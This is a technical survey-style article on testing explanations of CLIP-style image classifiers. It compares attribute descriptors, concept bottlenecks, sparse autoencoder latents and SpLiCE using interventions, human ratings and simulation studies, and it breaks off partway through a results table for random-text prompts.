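# Testing explanations of CLIP-style models by intervention and by plausibility

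## How CLIP classifies an image and where its explanations come from

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021 for matching pictures with text. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training brings the vector of a picture close to the vector of its own caption. Other groups have since built models with the same design, and "CLIP-style model" refers to all of them. People use these models to sort images into categories, to search picture collections, and as the visual part of larger systems.

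People can't interpret the vectors directly, so researchers explain a classification in words, usually with a list of attributes. For example, they might say the model labelled a picture a strawberry because it shows something red, with seeds. An externally generated attribute is a phrase taken from a language model, a person or a word list without consulting the model under study. An internally derived feature is a direction or unit that someone extracts from the model's own activations (the numbers its layers compute while producing an answer) and then names. Either can read well and still misdescribe the computation. Checking whether it does requires an intervention, which means changing the prompt, the picture or the model's intermediate activations and observing the output. Asking people whether the explanation sounds right measures its plausibility instead. It is also unclear which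 of these tests can distinguish externally generated attributes from internally derived ones.

### Scoring an image against text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step took a batch of N pairs (32,768 in their runs), which gives N × N ways of putting an image next to a text. The training objective raised the similarity of the N true pairings and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between an image vector v and a text vector t:

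sim(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, it equals their dot product.

CLIP can classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a strawberry." or "A photo of a lemon." The text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, the image encoder does the same for the image, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. Radford and colleagues also rescale the similarities and convert them into probabilities, which does not change the order of the classes. They point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Each class is a direction in the shared space, and an image's score is how far it lies along that direction.

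This procedure has no explicit step that checks for red or seeds. If colour contributes to the score for "strawberry", it does so inside the encoders, and the effect can't be seen from the single number per class.

### Descriptors

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, replaced the one prompt per class with several. They asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model trained on text alone, for features that help to distinguish a given category in a photo. Each line of the answer became a descriptor, an externally generated attribute placed in a text prompt for a class. For the strawberry, Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, show "small, red fruit" and "green leaves" as typical products of this method. The template joins each phrase to the class name, which yields prompts such as "strawberry,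 which is a small, red fruit" and "strawberry, which has green leaves". The score of class c for image x is the mean over its descriptor prompts:

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) · Σ φ(d, x), summed over every d in D(c)

D(c) is the set of descriptors for the class, |D(c)| is their number, and φ(d, x) is the similarity between the image and the prompt for descriptor d. Menon and Vondrick introduce φ as a log probability, but they compute it as CLIP's cosine similarity, which is not a log probability. Suppose a photo scores 0.31 on the red-fruit prompt and 0.27 on the green-leaves prompt, so strawberry gets the average, 0.29. If the lemon prompts average 0.24, the classifier chooses strawberry over lemon. If a photo shows no leaves, only one term of the sum is lower. Dividing by the number of descriptors allows classes to have lists of different lengths. The class name stays in the prompt because many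 descriptors are relative to it. For example, a long tail on a mouse is still shorter than a short tail on an elephant.

The appeal of this method is that one can explain a score by reading off which terms were high. Menon and Vondrick call the classifier explainable by construction and contrast it with prompt ensembling, in which Radford and colleagues averaged the text vectors of 80 hand-written prompts into one vector per class. For vectors of length 1, the mean of the similarities equals the dot product of the image vector with the mean text vector, so the two scores differ only in whether the mean text vector is rescaled to length 1. An ensemble of "A photo of a big strawberry" and "A photo of a small strawberry" also breaks up into a sum, but nobody would read its terms as reasons. A sum explains a decision by attributes only if each term measures its attribute, and each term in Menon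 and Vondrick's classifier measures similarity to a whole prompt, including the class name. Gare and colleagues found that without the class name, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, falls from 59.5% to 15.5%.

### Concept bottlenecks

The concept bottleneck model is older than CLIP. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as a classifier of the form

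ŷ = f(g(x))

where g maps the input x to a short list of named concept scores and f maps those scores to the prediction ŷ. Nothing else passes from input to output. In one of their applications, g estimated ten clinical findings from a knee x-ray, among them bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and f graded the severity of arthritis from those ten numbers. In the other, the concepts were 112 attributes of birds, such as wing colour. Both datasets came with human labels for the concepts.

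A CLIP-style model removes the need for such labels, since its text encoder can score any phrase against any image. The usual construction has an image vector, a row of concept scores and a linear head:

v = image encoder(x)

a(j) = v · t(j)

score(c) = Σ W(c, j) · a(j), summed over all concepts j

Here t(j) is the text vector of concept j, a(j) is its concept score, and W(c, j) is the learned weight of concept j for class c. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built their bottleneck, LaBo, this way in *Language in a Bottle*. GPT-3 produced 500 sentences about each class, a smaller language model cut them into short phrases, and string matching removed the class names. A selection step then kept phrases that matched the training images of only a few classes, while also favouring a varied set. Training on labelled images set the weights. The descriptor classifier of Menon and Vondrick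 fits the same scheme but does not train the weights. It sets W(c, j) to 1/|D(c)| for the class's own descriptors and to zero for all others, and it keeps the class name in the concept text.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) also began with phrases from GPT-3, but the network they wanted to make readable did not have to be CLIP, and for ImageNet it was an ordinary image classifier. For each phrase, they fitted a direction in that network's activation space so that activations along it followed CLIP's scores for the phrase across the training images. They discarded phrases that fit poorly, then trained a head with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

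### Sparse autoencoders and SpLiCE

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no phrases to start with. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*:

z = σ(E(v − b))

v̂ = Dz + b

The vector v now stands for activations from some layer of the model. The encoder matrix E, the offset b and the function σ turn it into the sparse code z; σ might set all negative entries to zero, or keep only the k largest. The decoder matrix D turns the code back into an approximation v̂. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is the direction which that latent contributes when it is active. Training minimises

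‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises an inaccurate copy. The right-hand term adds up the absolute values in z to penalise using many latents, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Kulkarni and colleagues used 65,536 latents for activation vectors of 1,024 numbers.

The reconstruction v̂ never matches the original activation v exactly. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) include the difference as an explicit error term, so that v = v̂ + ε(v). No list of latents covers what the model does with ε. Replacing v with v̂ in the model therefore changes its computation even before any latent is edited.

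The SAE's position in the model also affects how its latents influence the class score. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, trained theirs on CLIP's final image vector, which is compared with the text vectors. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs at every layer of the image encoder, a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into patches and passes a stack of layers one vector per patch, plus an extra vector that becomes the output. A latent in a middle layer can reach the class score only through the layers above it.

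A newly trained latent has an index but no name. Rao and colleagues compare its decoder column with the text vectors of 20,000 common English words and assign the nearest word. Kulkarni and colleagues use CLIP-Dissect, which picks from a ready-made list the concept whose CLIP scores across many images best match the latent's activations. Both methods always return a word, but Rao and colleagues note that sparsity does not guarantee that a latent corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

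*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) approximates an image vector as a weighted sum of word vectors. The word vectors are CLIP's text vectors for 15,000 words and two-word phrases common in web image captions, used in place of a learned dictionary. The weights are non-negative and nearly all zero. CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the shared space, so the method first subtracts the average image vector from the image vector and the average word vector from each word vector.

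### Direction, name and selection

These methods can differ in where they get the direction along which they measure an image, where that direction's name comes from, and what selected it for a particular class. The terms "external" and "internal" combine these three differences into a single distinction.

| Method | Direction | Name | Selection for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptors (Menon and Vondrick) | CLIP's text encoder, from class name plus phrase | GPT-3 | GPT-3, from the class name; no images |
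| LaBo (Yang and colleagues) | CLIP's text encoder, from the phrase alone | GPT-3 | GPT-3 proposes; training images filter and weight |
| Label-free bottleneck (Oikarinen and colleagues) | Fitted in the network's activations to follow CLIP's scores | GPT-3 | A sparse head trained on labelled images |
| SpLiCE (Bhalla and colleagues) | CLIP's text encoder, centred | Frequent words in web captions | None at first: a solver picks words for each image |
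| Named SAE latents (Rao and colleagues) | Learned from CLIP's activations | Nearest word in an English word list | A sparse head trained on labelled images |

Every row combines something internal to the model with something external. An SAE latent's direction comes from inside the model, but its name comes from an English word list, so the name can be wrong even when the latent affects the model's output. GPT-3 writes the descriptors, but CLIP encodes each one as the direction used in the calculation. The label-free bottleneck finds its directions in the network's activations, but it uses phrases to search for them. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) is even harder to place because it imposes sparsity while CLIP trains, so its features are part of the model from the start and don't have to be extracted later.

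A comparison between GPT-3 descriptors and SAE latents therefore changes direction, name and selection at once, so a difference in the outcome could come from any of them. Gare and colleagues ran a more careful comparison that kept GPT-3's pool of phrases and changed only the selection, using training images to rank the phrases for each class.

The methods also differ in what they explain. A descriptor classifier or a bottleneck is a new classifier built around CLIP, and its attribute scores are used in the decision by design. The plain classifier that compares a picture with "A photo of a strawberry." doesn't compute descriptor scores, so using them to explain its choices means guessing about one system from how another works. SAE latents are computed from the plain classifier's own activations, but the SAE is also an addition, and whether the model relies on the directions it finds still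 has to be tested.

### What an attribute list can assert

Someone who explains the label "strawberry" with the words "red, with seeds" may be asserting any of four things.

- The attribute is true of the class. Anyone who knows strawberries can check this without the model. GPT-3 sometimes fails even here: for the ImageNet class "Vespa", an Italian scooter, it described a wasp.
- The score is grounded in the image. The number attached to "red" rises when the picture shows red and falls when it does not. Menon and Vondrick give a case where this breaks down: the prompt "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" matched stock photos of jaguars better than stocky jaguars.
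- The output uses the score. Changing the score for "red", with all else held fixed, changes the class score in the way the explanation implies. This property is causal use.
- A person can predict the model from it. Given the explanation, someone can say what the model will do with a green, unripe strawberry. The usual word is simulatability.

Any of these can hold while another fails. In ImageNet-Sketch, a variant of ImageNet made of line drawings, every strawberry is colourless, so "red" is true of the class but false of each picture. A score for "red" may respond correctly to red in the image and still have zero weight in the head. The head may also give a large weight to a score that is labelled "red" but responds to market stalls.

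Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. It is a fact about the reader, so it does not belong on the list. It is closest to truth of the class, the only item a reader can judge from general knowledge alone. Yang and colleagues had annotators judge separately whether a phrase was factual and whether it was groundable in images. Kulkarni and colleagues call a latent interpretable if it closely matches its assigned concept, and steerable if setting it moves the output towards that concept. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires an explanation to be readable by humans, open to controlled experiment and precise enough to permit intervention.

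Whether a model causally uses a concept is a fact about the model, not about the world. Koh and colleagues state that they intervene on the predicted concept inside the model. Their example is swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. A model that grades arthritis partly from a swelling score still causally uses that score.

### Where one can intervene

There are four places: the prompt, the concept score, the activation and the image.

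Editing the prompt changes the text vectors but not the image vector. For the class "wedding", GPT-3 wrote a descriptor that had the groom in a tuxedo, and Menon and Vondrick broadened it to include a dashiki and a kimono. Their formula scores a class by the mean similarity of its descriptors, so removing a descriptor with below-average similarity raises the score. In the invented example above, removing "green leaves" raises strawberry's score from 0.29 to 0.31, even if the leaves are clearly visible.

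In a bottleneck, one can overwrite a concept score directly. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct its score, and f then recomputes the grade. If the head is linear, raising a(j) by δ changes the score of class c by W(c, j) · δ, so the effect is known beforehand. Every concept with a nonzero weight therefore has causal use by construction, and the edit cannot show whether the concept score was grounded. According to Koh and colleagues, the validity of such edits depends on how well the predicted concepts match the true ones.

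Researchers can intervene inside the encoder by ablation, which removes an element or sets it to zero or to its average, or by steering, which sets a feature to a chosen value. Joseph and colleagues set one latent's activation to a fixed strength on every patch, ran the remaining layers, and compared CLIP's probabilities over a large vocabulary before and after. The later layers are not linear, so the effect cannot be read directly from a weight matrix. The chosen value may push the activations outside the range that real images produce, a possibility Joseph and colleagues raise for some of their own latents.

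Editing the image affects every later step of the classification. A tester can repaint the strawberry grey or collect a counterfactual image pair, which is two images meant to differ in only one attribute. The method needs no access to the model's internals and works the same way whether the attribute came from GPT-3 or from a latent. Its weakness is that changing one attribute can change others too. A grey strawberry may also look like an old photograph or a plastic toy, which mixes the model's response to those resemblances with its response to the colour.

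## What people's ratings and predictions can show

The simplest way to test an attribute list is to show it to people. They can judge whether "red, with seeds" is true of strawberries, fits the photograph, or sounds like a good reason for the label, which measures plausibility. They can also use the list to predict the model's output for a new picture, which measures simulatability.

### Plausibility and simulatability

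To measure plausibility, a tester shows an explanation E to n people and averages their ratings:

plausibility(E) = (1 / n) · Σ r(i, E), summed over the n raters

Here r(i, E) is the rating that person i gives E. The formula does not include the model, so replacing the model while keeping the text of E would not change the expected ratings.

Simulatability depends on the model. Let M(x) be the model's output for an input x. Let h₀(x) be a person's guess at that output without the explanation, and h₁(x) the guess with its help:

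gain = P(h₁(x) = M(x)) − P(h₀(x) = M(x))

P is the share of test inputs for which the guess is right. The subtraction is necessary because people can guess many outputs without an explanation.

An explanation can get high ratings without helping people predict the model's answers, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a classifier might answer "strawberry" mainly when it detects a small cardboard punnet. Most readers would accept "red, with seeds" as the reason, but it would lead them to guess wrongly about a punnet of cherries. "Anything in a cardboard punnet" is a poor reason to call something a strawberry, but a reader given that explanation would guess correctly.

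Some of the word lists that Bhalla and colleagues derived from CLIP's image vectors include words that seem out of place. For the ImageNet class "kimono", "doll" is the seventh most common concept, although every photograph in the class shows a real person. For monarch butterflies, "lilac flowers" ranks high, and nearly half of the validation photographs contain purple flowers. A rater asked whether "doll" is relevant to a picture of a woman in a kimono should give it a low mark. Bhalla and colleagues interpret the word as a sign of bias, either in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. If they are right, "doll" is among the most informative words on the list.

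They also ran into the conflict when they designed the method. As an automatic substitute for human judgement, they measured how close their word lists came to captions that people had written for the same pictures. Allowing negative weights brought the weighted sum slightly closer to CLIP's own image vector but moved the words further from the captions. They kept the weights non-negative because the list reads better, even though it matches the vector a little less accurately.

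Simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output from an explanation, doesn't show that the model uses the features the explanation names. If punnets nearly always carry a price tag, an explanation that names the price tag will help people predict the model's output on ordinary photographs, even if the tag has no effect on the model. Only a picture with one and not the other would reveal the mistake.

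### Is the attribute true?

Saha, Van Horn and Maji (2024), in *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions*, asked GPT-4 which characteristics distinguish each class from others in a photo, and it wrote about 20 sentences per class. Human checkers compared all the sentences for four to six classes in each of three datasets, covering birds, cars and aircraft, with Wikipedia, the bird guide All About Birds and similar sites. They marked 2–4% of the sentences as unsure. Of the rest, they judged 96% correct for both birds and cars, and 90% for aircraft. They checked roughly a hundred sentences per dataset, so one sentence shifts the result by about a percentage point.

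Many of the errors for aircraft were measurements. For example, GPT-4 gave one plane a range of about 3,600 kilometres, while Wikipedia listed 3,100 and later 2,770. The sentences that passed included one about the downy woodpecker's drumming and one about the umbrella stored in the rear door of a Rolls-Royce Ghost. Both are true, but a photograph would rarely show either. These percentages measure only whether the attributes are true of the class, not the other things an attribute list can assert.

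Yang and colleagues asked a seemingly identical question about the phrases in their bottleneck, LaBo, and got a much lower figure. They showed raters ten photographs of a class and asked which ones the phrase described. The phrase's factuality is the share of photographs selected, and it averaged 24.0% over 11 datasets. The average was 28.0% on the bird dataset and 11.6% on the aircraft dataset, both of which Saha and colleagues also used.

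GPT-3, not GPT-4, wrote the phrases for LaBo, and the raters saw only those to which the classifier gave the most weight. But the wording of the question probably explains much of the gap between the two studies. GPT-4 wrote that male downy woodpeckers, but not females, have a red patch at the back of the head. A checker with a bird guide marks this as correct, while a rater looking at ten photographs should skip all the females and every male that faces the camera. For the Gulfstream IV, a business jet, one of LaBo's three most heavily weighted phrases is "first flown in 1985", which no photograph can show. So one author could report that a list is more than 90% correct and another that a similar list is less than 30% factual.

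The truth of an attribute also has little to do with whether the model can use it. With class names alone, the CLIP model that Saha and colleagues tested classified 50.54% of bird photographs correctly. Adding GPT-4's sentences raised this to 50.71%. On cars, the sentences lowered accuracy from 69.72% to 69.47%. Saha and colleagues then trained CLIP further on images and sentences from other classes in the same datasets. This changed the model but not the truth of the original sentences, and accuracy with those sentences on the test classes rose to 53.34% for birds and 71.63% for cars. Further training with class names alone raised bird accuracy to only 50.81%, so seeing more bird photographs does not account for the gain.

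### Does the score pick out the attribute?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's score for a phrase matched what people understand by the phrase. They argue that if a concept named "usually round" gives high scores to both circles and stripes, its name does not describe the computation. For each phrase, they took the ten images that CLIP scored highest and asked raters which ones the phrase described. Their measure, groundability, is the share of these images that raters selected.

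Showing raters the top-ranked images is a partial test of grounding. It can reveal that a score is high for images that lack the attribute. It can't show that removing the attribute from an image would lower the score, because raters see only the top-ranked images, which differ from the rest in many ways at once.

Both measures used the same procedure. Yang and colleagues drew 20 classes at random from each dataset and took the five phrases with the largest weights for each class, which made 100 phrases per dataset. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged each phrase, and 477 people took part in total. Each screen showed the ten images under test and two control images from other classes. If a worker selected a control image, Yang and colleagues discarded that worker's answer for the phrase, unless all the workers had made the same choice. This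 removed 18% of the answers. The rule filters out careless answers but can also remove careful ones, since a phrase such as "small and black" may well be true of a random control image. Before filtering, pairs of workers agreed 69.83% of the time.

The table gives the averages over the 11 datasets for LaBo and for two versions with one component removed.

| Bottleneck | Factuality | Groundability |
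|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 24.0% | 14.1% |
| Phrases picked at random from GPT-3's pool | 22.8% | 22.5% |
| Weights started at random, not from GPT-3's pairing of phrases with classes | 14.1% | 20.2% |

In the full system, raters accepted on average fewer than two of the ten images that CLIP ranked highest for a phrase. When Yang and colleagues replaced their selection step with a random draw, groundability, the share of these images that raters accepted, rose by more than half. The largest rise, from 8.1% to 29.9%, was on a dataset of human actions such as archery and drumming. Groundability fell on ImageNet and on a collection of skin tumour images.

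The selection step raised the classifier's average accuracy across the datasets from 59.24% to 63.03% with one training image per class, and from 85.06% to 85.71% with the full training sets. But on most of the datasets, it also made the names of the classifier's concepts less reliable. Yang and colleagues suggest that selection leads to more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match to the right images.

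Some of the low scores are partly due to the images rather than CLIP. Images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are so small that workers marked "blue nose and tail" as not referring to anything visible. Groundability was only 5.7% for CIFAR-10, but random selection reached 23.1% on the same images, so resolution can't be the whole explanation.

A few of LaBo's phrases are obviously wrong for their class. In CIFAR-10, the three phrases with the largest weights for "horse" include "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", and the three for "frog" include "two short, sharp horns on its head". The scores for both phrases affect the output, but the first score can't be measuring a truck's cargo bed in a photograph of a horse, and it takes a human reader to notice that the phrase is the wrong name for it.

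### Which explanation do people prefer?

Other studies asked people to compare explanations. In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) looked for a small set of attributes that could serve a whole dataset. Their method trains a few vectors on labelled images, keeping them in the region of CLIP's text vectors. It then replaces each vector with the nearest phrase from a pool GPT-3 wrote.

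Yan and colleagues tested their learned attributes on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks, because people would struggle to compare attributes for hundreds of classes at once. They compared their learned set of four attributes with 100 sets of four drawn at random from the same pool. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers looked at sample images and judged which set would be more useful for sorting the ten classes. Workers chose the learned set in 31.6% of cases and the random set in 19.0%, and called it a tie in 49.4%.

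Excluding ties, workers preferred the learned set about 62% of the time. All 100 comparisons used the same learned set, so the result is about those four phrases and is weak evidence about the method. The workers also saw no output from the classifier. They judged whether the attributes would help someone tell cats from ships, which depends on what cats and ships are like. Of the four claims an attribute list can be used to make, this is closest to the claim that the attributes are true of the class, but it also requires that they separate one class from another. Yan and colleagues note that the preference agrees with their classification results, but the workers' choices can't show that the set did well in classification for the same reasons that workers preferred it.

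Bhalla and colleagues ran a comparison that seems to come closer to the model. They took 20 random ImageNet photographs that were classified correctly and showed people the six most important concepts for each, according to their own method, SpLiCE, and one of two alternatives. The alternatives were the label-free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues, whose user study served as the template for this one, and IP-OMP, which builds a classifier from sparse combinations of concepts chosen for the task. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the model's prediction, and informativeness.

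Relevance to the image is a judgement about whether the words fit the picture. It gives some indirect evidence of grounding, since a weight on "beach" is more credible if the picture shows a beach. Informativeness is simply plausibility. For relevance to the prediction, participants could judge only whether the words would be a good reason for the label, because they saw a photograph, a label and six words but not the computation. Their ratings therefore don't test causal use. Someone who thinks "stripes" is a good reason to say "zebra" will rate it highly for any classifier that gets zebras right.

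SpLiCE did better on all three questions. Bhalla and colleagues report that the preference for SpLiCE was significant, at a threshold of p = 0.01, for relevance to the image and for informativeness. They do not claim significance for relevance to the prediction, the only question that refers to the model's decision.

Part of SpLiCE's advantage on relevance to the image also comes from how the two methods work. SpLiCE chooses words whose vectors add up to CLIP's image vector, so anything prominent in the photograph is a candidate. The label-free bottleneck lists the concepts that contribute most to one class in its own classifier. The methods explain different systems, and SpLiCE's words should describe the picture better even if both explanations are perfectly accurate about their own model. Both vocabularies also come from outside the models, so the study can't show how GPT-3's attributes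 compare with features extracted from a model's activations.

### The case for ratings

Ratings are still useful because people ask for explanations to understand something, and an explanation that nobody can follow doesn't help them do that, even if every number in it is correct. LaBo uses 50 phrases per class by default, which comes to 10,000 for a dataset of 200 bird species. Yan and colleagues point out that nobody can realistically check thousands of attributes to understand a decision.

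Raters also catch faults that barely show in a classifier's accuracy. They would see at a glance, for example, that a list of attributes was gibberish. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-3's attributes with phrases made by drawing words at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases of each kind, the classifier trained on GPT-3's attributes recognised 67.64% of the birds, and the one trained on random phrases recognised 64.79%. For cars, the figures were 75.13% and 75.09%. With only four phrases of each kind, the gap on the birds was much wider, at 12.98% against 2.42%. Yan and colleagues conjecture that random phrases give nearly perpendicular directions, and that enough of these preserve the information in the image vector whatever the phrases mean.

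Yang and colleagues built bottlenecks for ImageNet from GPT-3's phrases, from definitions in the dictionary database WordNet, and from Wikipedia sentences. With the full training set, the accuracies were nearly the same, at 83.97%, 83.93% and 84.07% respectively, but raters found GPT-3's phrases clearly more factual and more groundable than the other two. In a plot of the text vectors, those of the WordNet and Wikipedia phrases tended to overlap with those of the class names, which may explain why these phrases did as well as GPT-3's. Such a phrase can help the classifier by acting as another name for the class, without describing how it looks.

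How strongly a bad rating counts against an explanation depends on what people were asked. If they see no red in the images that score highest for "red", that is evidence against the name "red", whatever the rest of the model does. If they say that "doll" is irrelevant to a kimono, the explanation may be wrong, or it may correctly describe a mistake in the model. A good relevance rating is also ambiguous, because people may give it to an accurate explanation of a sensible model or to a plausible but false explanation of a model that works strangely.

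### Predicting the model's output

Simulation tests avoid some of this ambiguity, because each prediction can be checked against the model's actual output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) describes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input.

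In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants first study explained examples and then predict the model's outputs for other inputs without seeing explanations, because an explanation can reveal the answer. For example, LaBo's top phrases for the class "water buffalo" include "heaviest living species of bovid" and a large head with short, curved horns. Anyone who reads that list beside a photograph can name the class without learning how the model works. Hase and Bansal also guarded against other problems by measuring how well people predicted before they saw explanations, making them answer every item, and balancing the items between correct and incorrect model outputs.

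One study tested five kinds of explanation on classifiers for film reviews and for census records. Few of them helped people predict the classifier's output. LIME, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the output, improved people's predictions for the census data. Showing people similar training examples helped in the counterfactual test, where they predicted how the output would change when the input was altered. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones improved their guesses. This is direct evidence that an explanation's plausibility can differ from its simulatability, meaning how well it helps people predict the model's output. The study used only text and tables, so the size of the effect for attribute lists and photographs is unknown.

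The balance between correct and incorrect outputs is especially important for image classifiers, because people are good at recognising objects. Trained on the full training data, LaBo correctly classified 92.45% of the test photographs in a dataset of 101 dishes. A cook who knew all the dishes but nothing about LaBo could predict its output for the same 92.45% by naming the true dish each time. Even a perfect explanation could improve the cook's score by only 7.55 percentage points. Without the comparison group, a worthless explanation would appear to help people make excellent predictions.

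The cook's strategy is right half the time if half of the items are LaBo's errors, and never right if all of them are. To do better, a person has to know when the model goes wrong and what it answers instead, which can't be worked out from general knowledge of food. By contrast, all 20 photographs in the SpLiCE study were classified correctly, so a participant who could name the objects would have predicted every output without an explanation. Even if Bhalla and colleagues had asked for predictions, correct ones would not have shown whether participants understood the model or only recognized the objects.

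Altered inputs help for a related reason. Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph of a strawberry in a punnet, and the fruit is then repainted grey. It is still a strawberry, but knowing that is no longer enough to predict whether the model will say "strawberry". A reader who believes that the label depends on "red, with seeds" should expect the score to drop. If the model relies on the punnet instead, the test will show that this prediction is wrong. The test needs some alterations that change the output and some that do not, because otherwise a person could succeed by always giving the same answer. The quality of the test items also depends on the quality of the edits.

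A list of attributes may not contain enough information for such a prediction, even if it is accurate. Take the invented strawberry photo again, with 0.31 on the red-fruit prompt and 0.27 on the green-leaves prompt, against a lemon average of 0.24. Suppose that grey paint lowers the red-fruit score to 0.20 and leaves the others unchanged. The strawberry average becomes

(0.20 + 0.27) / 2 = 0.235

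and the classifier switches to lemon. If the score had fallen only to 0.22, the average would have been 0.245 and the label would have stayed the same. The words "small, red fruit" and "green leaves" are identical in both cases. To tell them apart, a person would need to know the scores, the size of the change and the score of the nearest rival class.

Counterfactual simulation tests causal use indirectly. A person uses the explanation to predict how a change will affect the model's output, and the prediction is compared with the actual output. A wrong prediction may be due to a false explanation, or to a true one that the person misread or that left out too much. Ablation and steering avoid this problem because they don't rely on a person's prediction, but they do not show whether a person can learn anything useful from the explanation.

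### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, studied how well people can apply explanations made of weighted concepts. Participants saw a photograph of a scene and these explanations for several classes. They marked the concepts they found in the photograph and guessed which class the model had chosen. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the practical upper limit is about 32 concepts.

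Bhalla and colleagues cite this limit as one reason for keeping SpLiCE's lists short, and they recommend about 10 to 30 words per image. The label-free bottleneck, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class on ImageNet, is around the limit. LaBo's 50 phrases per class exceed it, so a person predicting LaBo's output would have to work from a shortened list. Items left off the list still affect the output, so a top-five list can look clear to a rater while omitting much of what determines the score.

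Yan and colleagues show that a bottleneck can sometimes work with fewer attributes. On the bird dataset, their method reached 60.27% accuracy with 32 attributes for all 200 species, while LaBo reached 60.93% with 200. They did not test whether people can predict the smaller classifier's output. With 32 attributes a person could at least try, although each species has its own 32 weights.

### Language models in place of participants

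Simulation studies need many participants, and each must learn about a model before making predictions. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model as the participant. The language model receives concept explanations of a classifier and predicts the classifier's outputs. The accuracy of these predictions is the explanation method's score. This makes it practical to compare many methods on the same items. *ConSim* reports that different language models rank the methods consistently.

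ConSim studies text classifiers, and consistency among language models does not show that people would agree with them about pictures. Language models have also learned what strawberries look like, so they can predict the right label without the explanation. If a comparison included attributes written by GPT-3, a language model might use phrases from another language model more easily than the names of SAE latents, for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

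No published simulation study appears to have compared attributes written by a language model with internally derived features of a CLIP-style model. Such a study would have to use the same classifier throughout. One group of participants would learn about it from GPT-3's attributes, another from named latents with their activations, and a third from unexplained examples of its outputs. All three would then predict its answers for the same misclassified and altered pictures. The lists of attributes and latents would need to be equally long, and either both or neither would need to show weights, since people might otherwise do better with one list because it was shorter or had numbers. Even then, people could do poorly with the latents because of the names they were given. A fourth group that saw example images for each latent instead of its name would help to test this.

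## Removing or replacing attributes in the prompt

The prompt is the easiest place to intervene because a tester only has to write new text. Several groups have edited prompts to check Menon and Vondrick's argument for their descriptors. When Menon and Vondrick added descriptors to the class names and averaged each class's score over its descriptor prompts, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.46% to 62.97%. They concluded that one can know an image was labeled "tiger" "because the model saw its stripes rather than its tail".

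This conclusion assumes that accuracy rose because of what the descriptors mean, which can be tested in two simple ways. If the assumption is right, replacing the descriptors with meaningless text should eliminate the gain, and the descriptors should still classify many of the images correctly when the class names are deleted.

### How large the gain is

The gain from descriptors depends on prompt wording. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, point out that Menon and Vondrick's descriptor prompts left out CLIP's usual opening words, "A photo of a". When Roth and colleagues used these words in both the plain and the descriptor prompts, the plain prompts reached 62.01% on ImageNet and the descriptor prompts 63.12%, a gain of 1.1 points instead of 4.5.

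Gare and colleagues measured the effect of the opening words alone. On ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs for the same 1,000 classes, the bare class name scored 49.39% and "A photo of a" plus the class name scored 51.34%. Descriptors without the opening words scored 52.84%. Adding four words that describe no class therefore gives more than half of the apparent benefit of descriptors on this dataset.

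### Random text in place of descriptors

Roth and colleagues first broke the link between GPT-3's descriptors and the classes. They drew a handful at random from all the descriptors GPT-3 had written for a dataset and attached the same handful to every class, so no descriptor could be a reason for choosing one class over another.

Roth and colleagues then dropped GPT-3 altogether. Their method, WaffleCLIP, replaces the descriptor with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". The number and length of the words match the averages for the dataset's class names. Each class gets 30 of these prompts, half with words and half with characters, and the score is the mean similarity, as before. They repeated the experiment with seven random seeds.

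The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets for three versions of CLIP. ViT-B/32 is a small vision transformer, ViT-L/14 is a larger one, and RN50 uses a convolutional network, an older type of image encoder. The figures for ViT-L/14 and RN50 come from the supplement to *Waffling around for Performance*.

| Text added to the class name | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | RN50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.34% | 67.34% | 52.51% |
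| GPT-3's descriptors for that class | 58.56% | 69.14% | 54.77% |
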